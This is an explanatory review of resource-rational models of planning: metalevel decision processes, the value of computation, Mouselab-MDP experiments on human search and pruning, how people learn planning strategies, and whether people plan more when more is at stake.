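| Standard | What it optimizes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Actions | The time it takes to choose an action |
| Type II rationality | Steps of thinking, followed by an action | The time it takes to choose the steps |
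| Bounded optimality | The program that a given machine runs | The work of finding the program |

A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the best move, but in a tournament it would run out of time long before then. A type II rational program would make only the most useful calculations, but choosing them could take longer than doing them. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because it compares whole programs by how well they perform on a real machine within the time limit. For a computer with eight megabytes of memory, there are 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results, and by definition the computer can run it. Nobody knows which program that is, and finding it may be harder than playing chess. Critics of the human version of the theory raise the same difficulty.

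Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied this standard to people, with the brain as the machine. In simplified notation, the resource-rational strategy is:

h* = argmaxₕ ( E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of using h] )

Here h is any strategy that a particular brain can carry out, E means the expected value, and "argmax" means the strategy with the largest difference. The cost includes the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. For planning, Consul and colleagues measure the cost as the number of planning steps times a fixed cost per step.

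Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good strategies for most decisions, so a person can use a rule that works without solving this equation. Because those processes are also limited, they expect people's strategies to fall somewhat short of the optimum. They present resource-rational analysis mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. A researcher describes the problem, lists the available mental operations and their costs, derives the best strategy and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again, which leaves a good deal of room to adjust the theory.

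### Thinking as a series of choices

What to think about next depends on what the agent has found out so far, so an agent can't settle on all its steps of thinking in advance. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, therefore describe thinking as a Markov decision process of its own, called a metalevel Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- **Belief states** describe what the agent knows so far. At the start, it might know only the odds of each reward in a decision tree.
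- **Computations** are the steps of thinking, such as working out the reward at one node.
- **The stop action** ends the thinking and carries out the plan that currently looks best.
- **Transitions** give the probability that a computation will lead to each new belief state. If a reward is equally likely to be +10 or −10, looking at it leads to one of two belief states, each with probability ½.
- **Rewards** are negative for computations, because each one has a cost. Stopping earns the expected value of the best plan, given what the agent knows by then.

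Some versions, such as the one that Consul and colleagues use, count stopping as one of the computations, which makes no difference to the results. Hay and colleagues proved that the value of any way of thinking is the expected value of the option it ends up choosing, minus the cost per computation times the expected number of computations. This is the resource-rational objective again, but now Bellman's equation applies to it. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, write the value of computation as:

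VOC(b, x) = Q(b, x) − Q(b, stop)

Q(b, x) is the total an agent in belief state b can expect if it performs computation x and then continues optimally, after subtracting the penalty for all its thinking. Q(b, stop) is the total it can expect if it acts immediately.

### When a loss should end the search

This model can produce pruning. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a route with two rewards. It already knows the first reward, which is −20 in one version of the problem and −5 in another. The second is equally likely to be +15 or −15, and the agent can use computation to find out which.

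If the first reward is −20, the whole route is worth either −5 or −35. The safe option is better in both cases, so looking further can't change the choice. The agent should therefore drop the branch, however little effort looking would take.

If the first reward is −5, the route is worth either +10 or −20. On average it is worth −5, so an agent that doesn't look will take the safe option and get 0. An agent that looks will take the route half the time, when it is worth 10, and the safe option otherwise, for an average of 5. Looking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 5.

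We can also work out how large a loss should end the search. After a first loss of L points, with L below 15, looking gains ½ × (15 − L) on average. If we count the effort of each look as c points, the agent should prune whenever L is more than 15 − 2c. The threshold is 13 points when c is 1 and 7 points when c is 4.

Some of this pruning is as safe as the computer methods described earlier, because no hidden reward could make up for a loss of 20. But when each look subtracts 4 from the agent's total, the agent also drops a route after a loss of 10. That route has a 50% chance of being worth 5, so looking gains only 2.5 on average. The agent sometimes misses the best plan this way, but on average it saves more by not looking than it loses.

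The rule also depends on what rewards might follow the loss. If the hidden reward were +140 or −140, looking past a loss of 20 would gain 60 points on average, and the agent should look unless doing so took a great deal of computation. The model differs here from the reflex that Huys and colleagues proposed for the six-box maze, in which a large loss tends to stop the search regardless of what the person gives up by stopping.

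### Why looking one step ahead isn't enough

An agent could try to save effort by valuing each step of thinking as if it were the last. Researchers call this the myopic, or meta-greedy, approach. It gives the right answer in the example above, but fails when a single step can't change the decision and two steps can.

Suppose the safe option is worth 12 and the route has two hidden rewards, each equally likely to be +10 or −10. The route is worth 0 on average. After the agent looks at one reward, the route's average value becomes either 10 or −10, both less than 12. A single look never changes the choice, so a myopic agent takes the safe option without looking, no matter how little effort a look takes.

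But suppose the agent plans to look again if it finds +10. The route is then worth either 20 or 0, so the agent gets 20 half the time and takes the safe 12 otherwise, an average of 16. If it finds −10 first, it takes the 12. With this plan, the agent therefore earns an average of ½ × 16 + ½ × 12 = 14 before accounting for the looks, which is 2 more than the safe option. It always looks once and looks again half the time, so looking reduces its earnings by 1.5c on average. The plan is worthwhile when 1.5c is less than 2, that is, when c is below 4/3.

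| Strategy | Average reward | Average looks | Net value if c = 1 | Net value if c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never look | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Look once | 12 | 1 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Look at both | 14 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| Look again only after +10 | 14 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 11.75 |

When each look deducts 1 from the payoff, the first look has a value of computation of 12.5 − 12 = 0.5, but a myopic value of −1.

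*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a less artificial case. An emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and can run weather simulations to help. Evacuating a city costs 1 unit, and failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit costs 20. At first each city has a 10% chance of being badly hit, so not evacuating costs 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average, and the manager should evacuate. In the paper's model, one reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5%. Not evacuating then costs 1 on average, the same as evacuating, so the first simulation gains nothing by itself. A second reassuring simulation lowers the average cost of not evacuating to about 0.67, which saves the manager about a third of a unit. The chance that both simulations are reassuring is about 86% (0.9 × 0.95), but a manager who considered only one at a time would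 see no reason to run the first.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic approach recommends more thinking, more thinking is optimal, though the approach may stop too soon. They also proved that the best strategy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation. In the example with two hidden rewards, perfect information is worth 2 points and each look costs 1, so the limit is an average of two looks, and the best strategy averages 1.5.

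That limit applies only to the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, and the agent can run simulations of the second option to find out which. Whenever the simulations have produced equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent knows no more than it did at the start. It can't recover the computation it has already used, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is. On rare occasions, an optimal agent will therefore use more computation than the decision is worth.

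Which option an agent should examine first can also depend on its other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and looking at either one lowers the agent's net value by 0.2. If these are the only options, the agent should look at A first, which gives an average net value of 1.05, compared with about 1.01 for starting with B. But if there is also an option C that is certain to be worth 1, the agent should start with B, because it can fall back on C if B turns out badly. Starting with B is then worth 1.2, compared with about 1.14 for starting with A. No method that scores A and B without considering the other options can get both cases right.

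### How researchers find the best strategy

For small problems, researchers can solve the model exactly by working backward, as in the button game. They start with the belief states where nothing is left to discover and the agent can only stop. Then they compare looking with stopping in states with one hidden reward, and continue back to the start.

*A resource-rational analysis of human planning* does this for a route-planning task called Mouselab-MDP, which makes planning visible. A person sees a map of circles that hide gains and losses, can click circles to reveal them for a fee, and then chooses a route. In this version, each route had three moves and the map had 12 circles, each hiding one of four amounts. Each circle is either still hidden or showing one of the four amounts, so there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible belief states.

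In simulations, the optimal strategy always clicked on a circle along one of the routes that currently looked best, much like best-first search. It stopped when the expected benefit of another click fell below the fee. The more it had revealed, the less good a route had to be for it to stop, so it behaved like a satisficer whose aspiration level falls over time. Simon's satisficers also lowered their aspiration levels, but here the comparison of benefit and fee sets the threshold at each point. Experiments with the same task have tested whether people behave this way.

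Exact solutions quickly become impractical as the problem grows. *Learning to select computations* reports results for decision trees in which every node hides a reward of +1 or −1. A tree with two levels of choices has 7 rewards and 3⁷ = 2,187 belief states. Three levels give 15 rewards and about 14 million belief states, and four give 31 rewards and about 618 trillion. The researchers solved the first two sizes exactly but didn't attempt the larger ones, which would have taken well over six hours.

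For larger trees they used a learned approximation. The benefit of thinking, before subtracting its cost, usually lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the benefit of taking one step and then stopping, and the upper one is the benefit of learning everything. Their program estimates the value of computation as a weighted mixture:

VOC ≈ w₁ · (benefit of one step) + w₂ · (benefit of knowing everything) + w₃ · (benefit of knowing everything relevant to this step) − w₄ · (cost of one step)

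The first three weights add up to 1, and w₄ is at least 1 to allow for the cost of later steps. The program tries different weights on thousands of simulated problems and keeps those that earn the most after subtracting the cost of thinking.

The example with two hidden rewards shows how this can correct the myopic mistake. One look has no immediate benefit, while knowing everything is worth 2. If the program puts all the weight on knowing everything and sets w₄ to 1.5, then at a cost of 1 its estimate of the first look's value is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is correct.

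On the trees that could be solved exactly, the learned strategy achieved 98.4% of the best possible score. Across all tree sizes, it earned a net 0.392 points per move, compared with 0.307 for the myopic approach. An agent that always looked at everything lost 1.74 points per move because it spent points on far more information than it could use.

These scores leave out the time spent choosing each computation, but the researchers included it in the tornado problem. Choosing a simulation took a few thousandths of a second, while running one took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, so choosing carefully was easily worth the time. Careful selection helped more with 30 cities than with 10. The researchers didn't count the time spent learning the weights, which an agent can spread over many decisions. The case for careful selection is weaker when each step of thinking takes little effort, as looking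 at the next branch presumably does for a person. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a simple rule learned in advance would work better in that case.

The method is limited because the time needed to calculate the benefit of knowing everything exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and because the program needs a complete model of the agent's own thinking. Consul and colleagues handled larger problems by splitting the metalevel problem into choosing a destination and planning the route. The program can switch destinations if the current one starts to look worse than the next best.

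### Teaching the strategies to people

Once a computer has found a good strategy, people may be able to learn it. Consul and colleagues describe tutors that Lieder and others developed in 2019 and 2020, which gave people feedback on every click as they practised the clicking task. The feedback included what the optimal strategy would have done, praise for good clicks, and a delay after bad ones, with longer delays for worse clicks. People learned the strategies, remembered them and used them on new problems with a similar structure. Watching videos of the optimal strategy worked just as well.

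These first tutors covered problems with three steps. The two-part method helped people with eight-step problems, which none of the earlier methods for discovering strategies had done. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) tested whether such gains could be explained by practice alone or by having any tutor at all. People whose tutor taught the discovered strategy learned to plan better than people who practised alone, and better than people whose similar tutor didn't teach the strategy.

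*Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) studied a more ordinary decision, choosing which project to pursue by asking experts to rate the candidates on several criteria. The discovered strategy was simple. The decision-maker asks one of the two most reliable experts to rate a project on the most important criterion and, if the rating is 5, asks the other. If both give a 5, the decision-maker chooses that project, and otherwise moves on to the next. The decision-maker asks at most five questions in total.

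People found it hard to ask about the same project again. Those whose tutor taught the full strategy did so when it required them to in only 11% of test problems, compared with 7% for those who had no tutor. The program's strategy scored higher than every group of people, including those the program had taught.

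## Do people plan the way the optimal model predicts?

In simple laboratory tasks, people plan roughly as the optimal model predicts. They look mainly at promising routes, stop sooner when they have found a good one, and change their search order when the large rewards move. But they tend to stop too early, prefer to plan forwards from the start even when another order would be just as good, and differ greatly from one another. Most of this evidence comes from Mouselab-MDP, the clicking task introduced in the previous section.

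### Making planning visible

Very different ways of planning can lead to the same choice. Li (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Choices and Response Times in Multi-stage Decisions*, had 45 people move through small decision trees and compared two models of their planning. In one model, people consider only the next reward at each stage, while in the other they compare whole routes from the start. Which model performed better depended on whether Li fitted the full spread of people's reaction times or only summaries of their behaviour.

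Mouselab-MDP gives researchers more evidence about a person's planning than the choice of route alone. Each click on a circle uses up either points or time, and the researchers treat it as one step of planning. They can therefore see which possibilities a person considered, in what order, and when the person stopped. In one version, the map has 16 circles and only eight routes, but more than 2.7 billion sequences of clicks are possible before someone chooses a route.

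### Good choices from imperfect searches

Callaway and colleagues first compared people with the optimal model in 2018, charging one point per click. The 51 people in the analysis averaged 6.54 points per problem after fees, compared with 9.33 for the optimal strategy. In 98.6% of problems, they took the best route given what they had seen, so almost all of the lost points came from their choice of what to look at.

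About 45% of the planning steps people took differed from the optimal strategy, but most of these mistakes lost little value. On average, people's steps had 86.8% of the highest possible value of computation. When people departed from the optimal strategy, they clicked on the wrong circle 65.5% of the time, stopped too early 28.3% of the time and stopped too late 6.3% of the time. Individuals varied widely. One person's steps never matched the optimal strategy, while another's matched it 81% of the time.

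The optimal model predicted clicks better than best-first, breadth-first and depth-first search did, even when those models could also satisfice and prune. But its log-likelihood, a measure of how well it predicted the clicks, was only 11.5% better than that of random clicking, compared with 8.3% for best-first search. Both gains were small partly because many circles are interchangeable, so no model could predict which of them a person would pick.

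Callaway's group published four larger experiments in 2022. In the first, 95 people solved 25 problems each, and each click made them wait three seconds instead of taking away points. They earned 0.92 points less per problem than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random. They clicked on a route that was currently the best, or tied for best, 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking.

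The optimal strategy keeps to the best-looking route between 75% and 100% of the time, depending on the cost of a click. Suppose one route starts with +5, another is completely hidden, and no circle holds more than +10. The +5 route is the better bet for someone who wants to decide quickly. But it can reach at most 25 points, while the hidden route could reach 30, so someone willing to click more has more reason to explore the hidden one. Consistent with this, people who clicked more kept less strictly to the best-looking route.

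People were less skilled at deciding when to stop. The optimal strategy depends somewhat on how good the best route is, but much more on how far it is ahead of the next best. When that gap grew by one standard deviation, the odds of stopping rose about 100-fold in the optimal model but only about fivefold in people. Random errors would make people look less sensitive to both factors, but people responded to the value of the best route almost as strongly as the model did, so they seem to have given too little weight to the gap in particular.

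### Competing against 48 simpler models

A fair test of the optimal model needs strong competitors. The 2022 study built 48 by combining three search orders (breadth-first, depth-first and best-first) with any selection of four shortcuts:

- stopping when a route is good enough
- stopping when one route is far enough ahead of the others
- dropping routes whose value falls too low
- looking only a limited number of steps ahead

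This gives 3 × 2⁴ = 48 models. The researchers fitted each model to each person's clicks on some problems and tested it on the rest, so a flexible model couldn't score best just by fitting noise.

In the first experiment, the optimal model predicted the clicks best overall, but it was the best model for only 45 of the 95 people. Some form of best-first search was best for 41. Best-first search is nearly optimal in this task, so those 41 people were planning well whichever model describes them correctly. The result gives little reason to think that people weigh the costs and benefits of each click, because always following the best-looking route would have worked almost as well.

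The second experiment therefore moved the large rewards to places where that habit would do badly. The map now had four separate paths of five circles each, and people could open a circle only after opening the ones before it. The third experiment went back to the original map but let people click anywhere.

| Where the largest gains and losses lie | What the optimal strategy resembles |
|---|---|
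| At the start of each path | Breadth-first search |
| Anywhere | Best-first search |
| At the end of each path | Depth-first search |
| At the end, with free clicking | Backward search |

When the extreme values are at the start, a person can compare the four paths by opening the first circle on each and ignoring the small amounts further along. When the extreme values are at the end, a person has to click through four nearly worthless circles to learn anything important, so it makes sense to finish one path before starting another. If people can click any circle, they can start at the end. People's clicks changed in these ways too. When the large rewards were at the end, they kept going past small early losses, and once they could click anywhere, they most often opened a final circle first.

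The optimal model predicted people's clicks better than any of the simpler models in seven of the eight environments across the four experiments. The exception was the four-path map with large rewards anywhere, where best-first search with a rule about the gap between routes did better. This is good evidence that people adapt how they search, but they had a lot of help. They saw examples of the rewards before they started, and in the second and third experiments they had to pass a quiz that asked where the largest ones could be. People might adapt much less if they had to work out the structure for themselves.

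### A preference for planning forwards

People usually inspected circles in the order a route would pass through them. When large rewards could be anywhere and clicking was unrestricted, the first and second steps of a route were equally informative, so the optimal strategy favored neither. Yet in the 2018 study, people inspected first-step circles 72.6% of the time and second-step circles only 10.0% of the time. In the corresponding version of the 2022 task, 92.4% of people's clicks were on circles that directly followed the start or an already opened circle on a route, compared with 75.5% for the optimal strategy.

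The preference for searching forwards was mostly harmless, since a strategy that only searched forwards did about as well there. It also appeared in the fourth experiment, in which 93 people acted as travel agents. They had to find a cheap route across an island of 11 cities, where a night in a hotel cost $25, $35, $50 or $100, and could check a city's price by typing in its name. The optimal model predicted their searches best, but only after the researchers added a preference for searching forwards; without it, breadth-first search predicted them better. People departed from the forward order in 7.2% of their searches, and were more likely to do so when it was more useful.

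Callaway's group suggested two reasons why searching forwards might be easier. Outside the laboratory, people often have to imagine the steps to a situation to find out whether they can reach it. It may also be easier to predict an action's result than to work out which action would produce a given result. Both reasons seem plausible, but the researchers added the preference for searching forwards to their model after seeing that people had it, so the model's improved fit doesn't explain why people have it.

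Individual differences might also reflect costs that the model leaves out. *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) extended the optimal model with several personal costs, including one for looking further into the future, and estimated each person's costs from their clicks. The extended model explained planning better than simpler ones. When an experiment deliberately changed the costs, the method could reliably recover the cost of looking ahead for about 70% of people. But the estimated costs didn't predict people's answers to questionnaires about their planning, life satisfaction or psychiatric symptoms. This isn't conclusive, because people don't always report their own habits accurately, but it is unclear whether the costs describe how someone plans in general or only how they click.

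### Does clicking resemble thinking?

Clicking gathers new information, while planning mostly means imagining the consequences of what one already knows. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that both serve to improve a later choice. But a person can imagine a move much faster than they can click on a circle and wait three seconds. The clicking task also requires little memory, and memory may be one of the main limits on ordinary planning.

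Callaway's group replied that their results agree with earlier studies that didn't involve clicking, in which people also followed promising lines and avoided exploring what came after large losses. They added that the task doesn't encourage searching forwards, so people who do it are probably bringing in a habit from everyday planning.

*Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking* (Callaway, Yu and Mattar, 2024) calls click tasks "heavy-handed" and uses eye tracking instead. The task had 11 locations arranged in a circle, with arrows showing the possible moves. A location's reward was visible only while the person looked at it. The rewards and arrows changed in every problem, and people had 15 seconds to plan and move. Because neighbouring locations on the screen weren't necessarily connected, people had to keep track of the routes in their heads.

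The 28 people in the analysis found a best route in 63% of problems and earned 75% of the available points. Always taking the larger immediate reward would have earned 73%, so looking ahead gained them very little. Before the first move, they looked at each location one step away 1.55 times on average, but at each location five steps away only 0.26 times. The deeper they got into a path, the less likely they were to continue along it, but they did not stop at a fixed depth.

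The eye movements also help with a problem from the maze studies, where planning that stops early looks the same as caring less about later rewards. In their choices, people gave future rewards only 57% as much weight as immediate ones. Counting only the rewards that a person had looked at raised this to 94%, so people mostly underweighted later rewards because they hadn't seen them.

People looked at rewards in an order that only partly resembled best-first search. They compared neighbouring options and went back to locations where they had found good rewards. But the rewards earlier on a path didn't affect whether they continued along it, whereas in best-first search they would. People also kept returning to the same places, and looking at a reward more often didn't give it more influence on their choice. The researchers suggest that people can't remember every unexplored branch, so they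 have to retrace their steps to find the places they want to consider. The optimal model of clicking has no such memory limit. Kuperwajs and colleagues list as an open question how best to search when the constraint is limited memory rather than a simple penalty for each step.

### Is pruning a reflex after all?

Huys and colleagues described pruning in the six-box maze as a reflex, partly because people continued to do it when it cost them points. Sezener and colleagues proposed instead that people drop a branch when further thought is unlikely to change their decision. Their agent relies on stored values beyond its horizon, as in plan-until-habit, but it also knows how uncertain each value is. The benefit of imagining one more step along a branch is:

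Benefit = E[max(V′, best alternative)] − value of the best branch now

V′ is what the branch will seem to be worth after the extra step. The agent doesn't know V′ yet, so it averages over its possible values. It extends the branch with the largest benefit, as long as that benefit outweighs the time the extra step takes.

Suppose an agent's best alternative is worth 20 points. Another branch starts with a loss of 70, and the agent's stored value for what follows is 60, so the branch seems to be worth −10. If one more step of thinking would shift this estimate by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 50 points, the expected benefit of that step is 8.4 points. With an initial loss of 140, the branch seems to be worth −80 and the expected benefit falls to 0.4. An agent that loses 1 point for each step of thinking would keep evaluating the branch after the smaller loss and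 prune it after the larger one. But if the stored value were so uncertain that the standard deviation was 200 points, the expected benefit of thinking past the loss of 140 would be about 40 points.

Sezener and colleagues simulated an agent that learned its stored values by wandering through the maze at random. The agent pruned more often as the large loss grew from 40 to 140 points, and less often when it could take more thinking steps. The model has no separate setting for reacting to losses, so the pruning came entirely from the calculation of benefits.

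This shows that pruning *could* be a sensible way to save effort. People lost points by pruning, but that doesn't prove it is a reflex, because a rule can be worthwhile on average and still lose points in some problems. However, the model did better than people on problems with only two moves. These problems have just four sequences to check, yet people often missed the best one when it contained a large loss. Saving effort is a weak explanation for this, because checking four sequences takes so little. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people stop early when more thinking doesn't seem worthwhile, but their simulation didn't test this, because it gave the agent a random number of steps instead of letting it decide when to stop.

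The model also values each step as if it were the last, which is the myopic approach from the previous section. In the 2022 clicking experiments, a myopic model generally predicted people's behaviour poorly, though that model had no stored values.

The eye-tracking study offers some support for the idea that pruning is a reflex. People were only slightly less likely to continue along a path after seeing a worse reward. Large losses had no special effect, even though the largest was slightly more extreme relative to the other rewards than the 140-point loss in the maze. The study suggests that strong pruning may depend on rewards staying the same long enough for people to learn a habit of avoiding them. Rewards were fixed in the maze but changed every time in the eye-tracking task. A better test, of the kind Sezener and colleagues propose, would keep the loss the same and vary the average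 and the uncertainty of what people have learned to expect after it. This should change how often people prune if they are weighing up the benefits, but not if they are reacting only to the loss.

### How people learn to plan

People might arrive at good strategies through trial and error, by repeating ways of thinking that have paid off.

He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, found that people learn within 35 problems how much to plan. When the hidden rewards ranged from −1,000 to 100, people clicked more as they gained experience, and averaged between five and six clicks whether each click deducted 1 point or 5. When the rewards ranged only from −6 to 6, they clicked less over time, averaging 2.59 clicks when each click deducted 1 point and 0.64 when it deducted 5.

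Learning an unfamiliar strategy is much harder. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, He and Lieder (2024) designed a version of the clicking task in which exactly one branch began with a gain. That branch always ended in two circles, one holding +50 and the other −50. Participants lost 1 point for clicking on a first-step circle and 30 for clicking on a final circle. The best strategy was to find the branch that began with a gain, click on one of its final circles, and go there if it held +50 or to the other one if it didn't. Guessing between the final circles earns 0 on average, while checking one first earns 50 − 30 = 20.

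Only 0.79% of the 349 people in the analysis used this strategy on the first problem, and 28.57% used it on the 120th. So people can discover a new planning strategy without being taught, but most didn't, even with a lot of practice. This limits how far we can generalize from the 2022 experiments, where the best strategies resembled ones people probably already knew.

He and Lieder then compared models of how people learned. For about 90% of people, a model that changed with experience fitted better than one that didn't. The most successful learning model, which accounted for about 61% of people, gradually strengthened the features of a person's planning that had led to better results. Another 39% fitted a model in which people repeat the kinds of clicks they have made most often, regardless of the outcome. Almost nobody fitted a model that chose from a fixed list of 79 known strategies,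 though the list included only a close approximation of the best strategy.

In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that could either act or take a small penalty to obtain a piece of information, such as the result of imagining a move. Without being given a search strategy, the network learned one in the eye-tracking task that resembled best-first search and reproduced the main patterns in people's eye movements. Trial and error can therefore produce a human-like search strategy, but this result doesn't establish that people learn theirs the same way.

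The simulated learners in the 2024 study also discovered the new strategy more slowly than people did. He and Lieder (2025) tried to close this gap in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* by adding three things to the model: an internal reward for finding useful information, a personal liking or dislike for effort, and an explicit estimate of what stopping now would earn. For about 70% of people, a model with at least one of these additions fit better than the original. People who fit the models with internal rewards or effort preferences planned more and scored higher, while those who fit the models with a stopping estimate tended to stop too soon. None of the new models learned as fast as people.

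## Do people plan more when more is at stake?

If thinking takes effort, people should do more of it when a good decision is worth more, and to some extent they do. In a laboratory game where planning improves the score, people plan more when points are worth five times as much. Online chess players think longer when more search would improve their move. People also think longer about classic reasoning problems when they could win more than a month's income, but they don't get much better at solving them.

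The theory predicts that higher stakes make people think more only when thinking could improve their choice. In the earlier example, people choose between a safe 0 and a route whose hidden second reward is equally likely to be +15 or −15. If the route starts with a loss of 5, looking at the hidden reward gains 5 points on average, so someone who counts the effort of looking as 10 points won't look. If every reward is five times larger, looking gains 25 points on average, which is worth the effort. But if the route starts with a loss of 20, it loses points even with the +15, so looking gains nothing at any stakes.

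### How the two-step task works

Much of the evidence comes from the two-step task described in the first section. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced it in 2011. In their version, people first choose between two symbols. One leads to screen A 70% of the time and to screen B otherwise, and the other has the opposite odds. Each screen offers two more symbols, whose chances of paying out drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so people have to keep learning.

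After a win on the less likely screen, model-free choice (habit) favours repeating the first choice, while model-based choice (planning) favours switching. People do some of both, so researchers estimate the balance by fitting a weight, w:

Q(a) = w · Q_planned(a) + (1 − w) · Q_habit(a)

Q_habit(a) is a running estimate of the reward that has followed choosing a. Q_planned(a) is the average value of the best symbol on each screen, weighted by the chance that a leads to that screen. If the best symbol on A pays out 50% of the time and the best on B 60%, the symbol that leads to A 70% of the time is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and the other is worth 0.57. The weight w ranges from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning).

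Planning in this task seems to use up a limited mental resource. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes an experiment in which people sometimes had to remember two numbers while they played. In those rounds, they relied heavily on habit and showed almost no sign of planning.

The weight is hard to interpret, partly because a clever habit can resemble planning and a mistaken plan can resemble habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that researchers also can't easily tell what people have learned in such tasks, including how accurately they track the odds of reaching each screen. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues question the usual practice of treating habits and model-free learning as the same thing.

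### A task in which planning didn't pay

A more basic problem with using the two-step task to study stakes is that planning more earns players almost nothing extra. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players ranging from pure habit to pure planning and found that this held for every combination of learning speed and randomness of choice they tested.

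The example above suggests why. A planner who correctly aims for screen B wins 57% of the time instead of 53%, and a player acting from habit will often pick the same symbol anyway. Kool and colleagues identified five features of the task that made planning less useful and changed all of them in a new version with spaceships and planets.

| Feature | Original task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
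| Range of payoffs | 25% to 75% chance of winning | −4 to +5 points |
| Typical drift per round | 5% of the range | 22% of the range |
| Where the first choice leads | The usual screen, 70% of the time | Always the same planet |
| Options at the second stage | Two | One |
| What one result reveals | A win or a loss | The exact payoff |

When payoffs are similar, it matters little which screen a player reaches. When they change slowly, a player relying on habit has time to adjust. Rare transitions take players who planned well to the wrong screen, and because each screen has two options, both screens probably have a decent one. A single win or loss is also weak evidence of a symbol's chance of paying out, so a planner has poor information. Fixing any one of these problems made little difference, but fixing them all made the simulated link between planning and earnings about 230 times as strong.

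Because each spaceship always reaches the same planet, the redesigned task needs another way to tell planning from habit. Each round starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship goes to the red planet and the other goes to the purple planet. Someone who finds a high payoff on the red planet with one pair can apply that knowledge to the other pair, but only by thinking about where the ships go. A model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately.

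Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online, assigned about half to each version of the task, and analysed data from 381. The median w was 0.27 in the original task and 0.48 in the redesigned one. In the redesigned task, people who planned more tended to earn more (correlation 0.55). Fitted earnings rose from 0.58 points per round for pure habit to 1.25 for pure planning. In the original task, the correlation was 0.10, and pure planning raised earnings by less than 1%.

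This suggests that people plan more when planning helps more, but the redesigned task also introduced losses and predictable transitions, and either might have prompted people to plan regardless of the benefit. It is also unclear why people planned at all in the original task. Kool and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed from everyday life that planning helps, or that the long training on how the task worked may have encouraged them to use what they had learned.

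### Five times the points

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, ran a better test by varying the stakes within each task. A cue at the start of every round showed people whether the points would count as normal or five times as much. The analysis included 98 people who played the redesigned task and 100 who played the original.

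People planned more for higher stakes in the redesigned task but didn't reliably do so in the original. The supplement to *Cost-Benefit Arbitration* gives figures from a model in which the stakes could affect every aspect of people's choices. In the redesigned task, the median w rose from 0.65 to 0.87, and the average increase was 0.32 standard deviations, a modest effect. In the original task, the average increase was only 0.05 standard deviations. People chose less randomly for higher stakes in both tasks, so those who played the original had noticed the cue.

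The theory predicts this pattern, and a simple rule of "plan harder when there is more to win" would not produce it. The pattern doesn't show that people plan the right amount, because the study did not independently measure how much effort planning took.

The result also bears on arbitration, the process that determines whether planning or habit controls a choice. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that whichever is expected to be more accurate takes control. Multiplying the points by five doesn't make either more accurate, so accuracy alone can't explain why people planned more when the stakes were higher. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* suggests that accuracy still matters. People planned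 more as a task grew more complex, but fell back on habit when it was both complex and uncertain.

In other theories, people estimate how much planning would improve a choice and compare that with the effort it takes. Kool and colleagues object that this estimate could itself take a lot of effort, which would defeat the purpose. They suggest that people learn from experience how much reward planning and habit each tend to bring in a given task, and count the effort of planning against it. This would explain why people ignored the stakes in the original task, where planning had earned them nothing extra.

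The benefit of planning can also depend on the person. In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026) had people spend 30 minutes collecting coins from three islands. Each island's supply ran down as they collected, and boats usually went to the expected island. People left an island sooner when they could expect more from the other islands, especially if they also planned their boat trips. Simulated players earned more when they took the other islands into account, but how much more depended on how randomly they chose. The study didn't vary the stakes, but it suggests that two people facing the same rewards can have different incentives to plan if one acts on their plans less consistently.

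### Thinking time in chess

Laboratory tasks are simple, and people do them for an hour at most. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied about 12.5 million games played on the chess website Lichess in 2019. The value of thinking varied from move to move, even though the prize didn't, because the obvious move is best in some positions and loses in others.

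They measured this value with Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human:

1. Stockfish searches one move deep and picks a move. This stands in for what a player would choose with hardly any thought.
2. It searches 15 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and picks a move again.
3. The deep search scores both moves, and the researchers convert the scores into chances of winning.
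4. The benefit of computation is the second move's chance minus the first's.

In one position, the shallow search's best move is to take a pawn with the queen. The deep search shows that this leaves the king open to a winning attack, so thinking is very valuable. If the shallow search's move would win 35% of the time and the deep search's move 60%, the benefit of thinking would be 0.25. When both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

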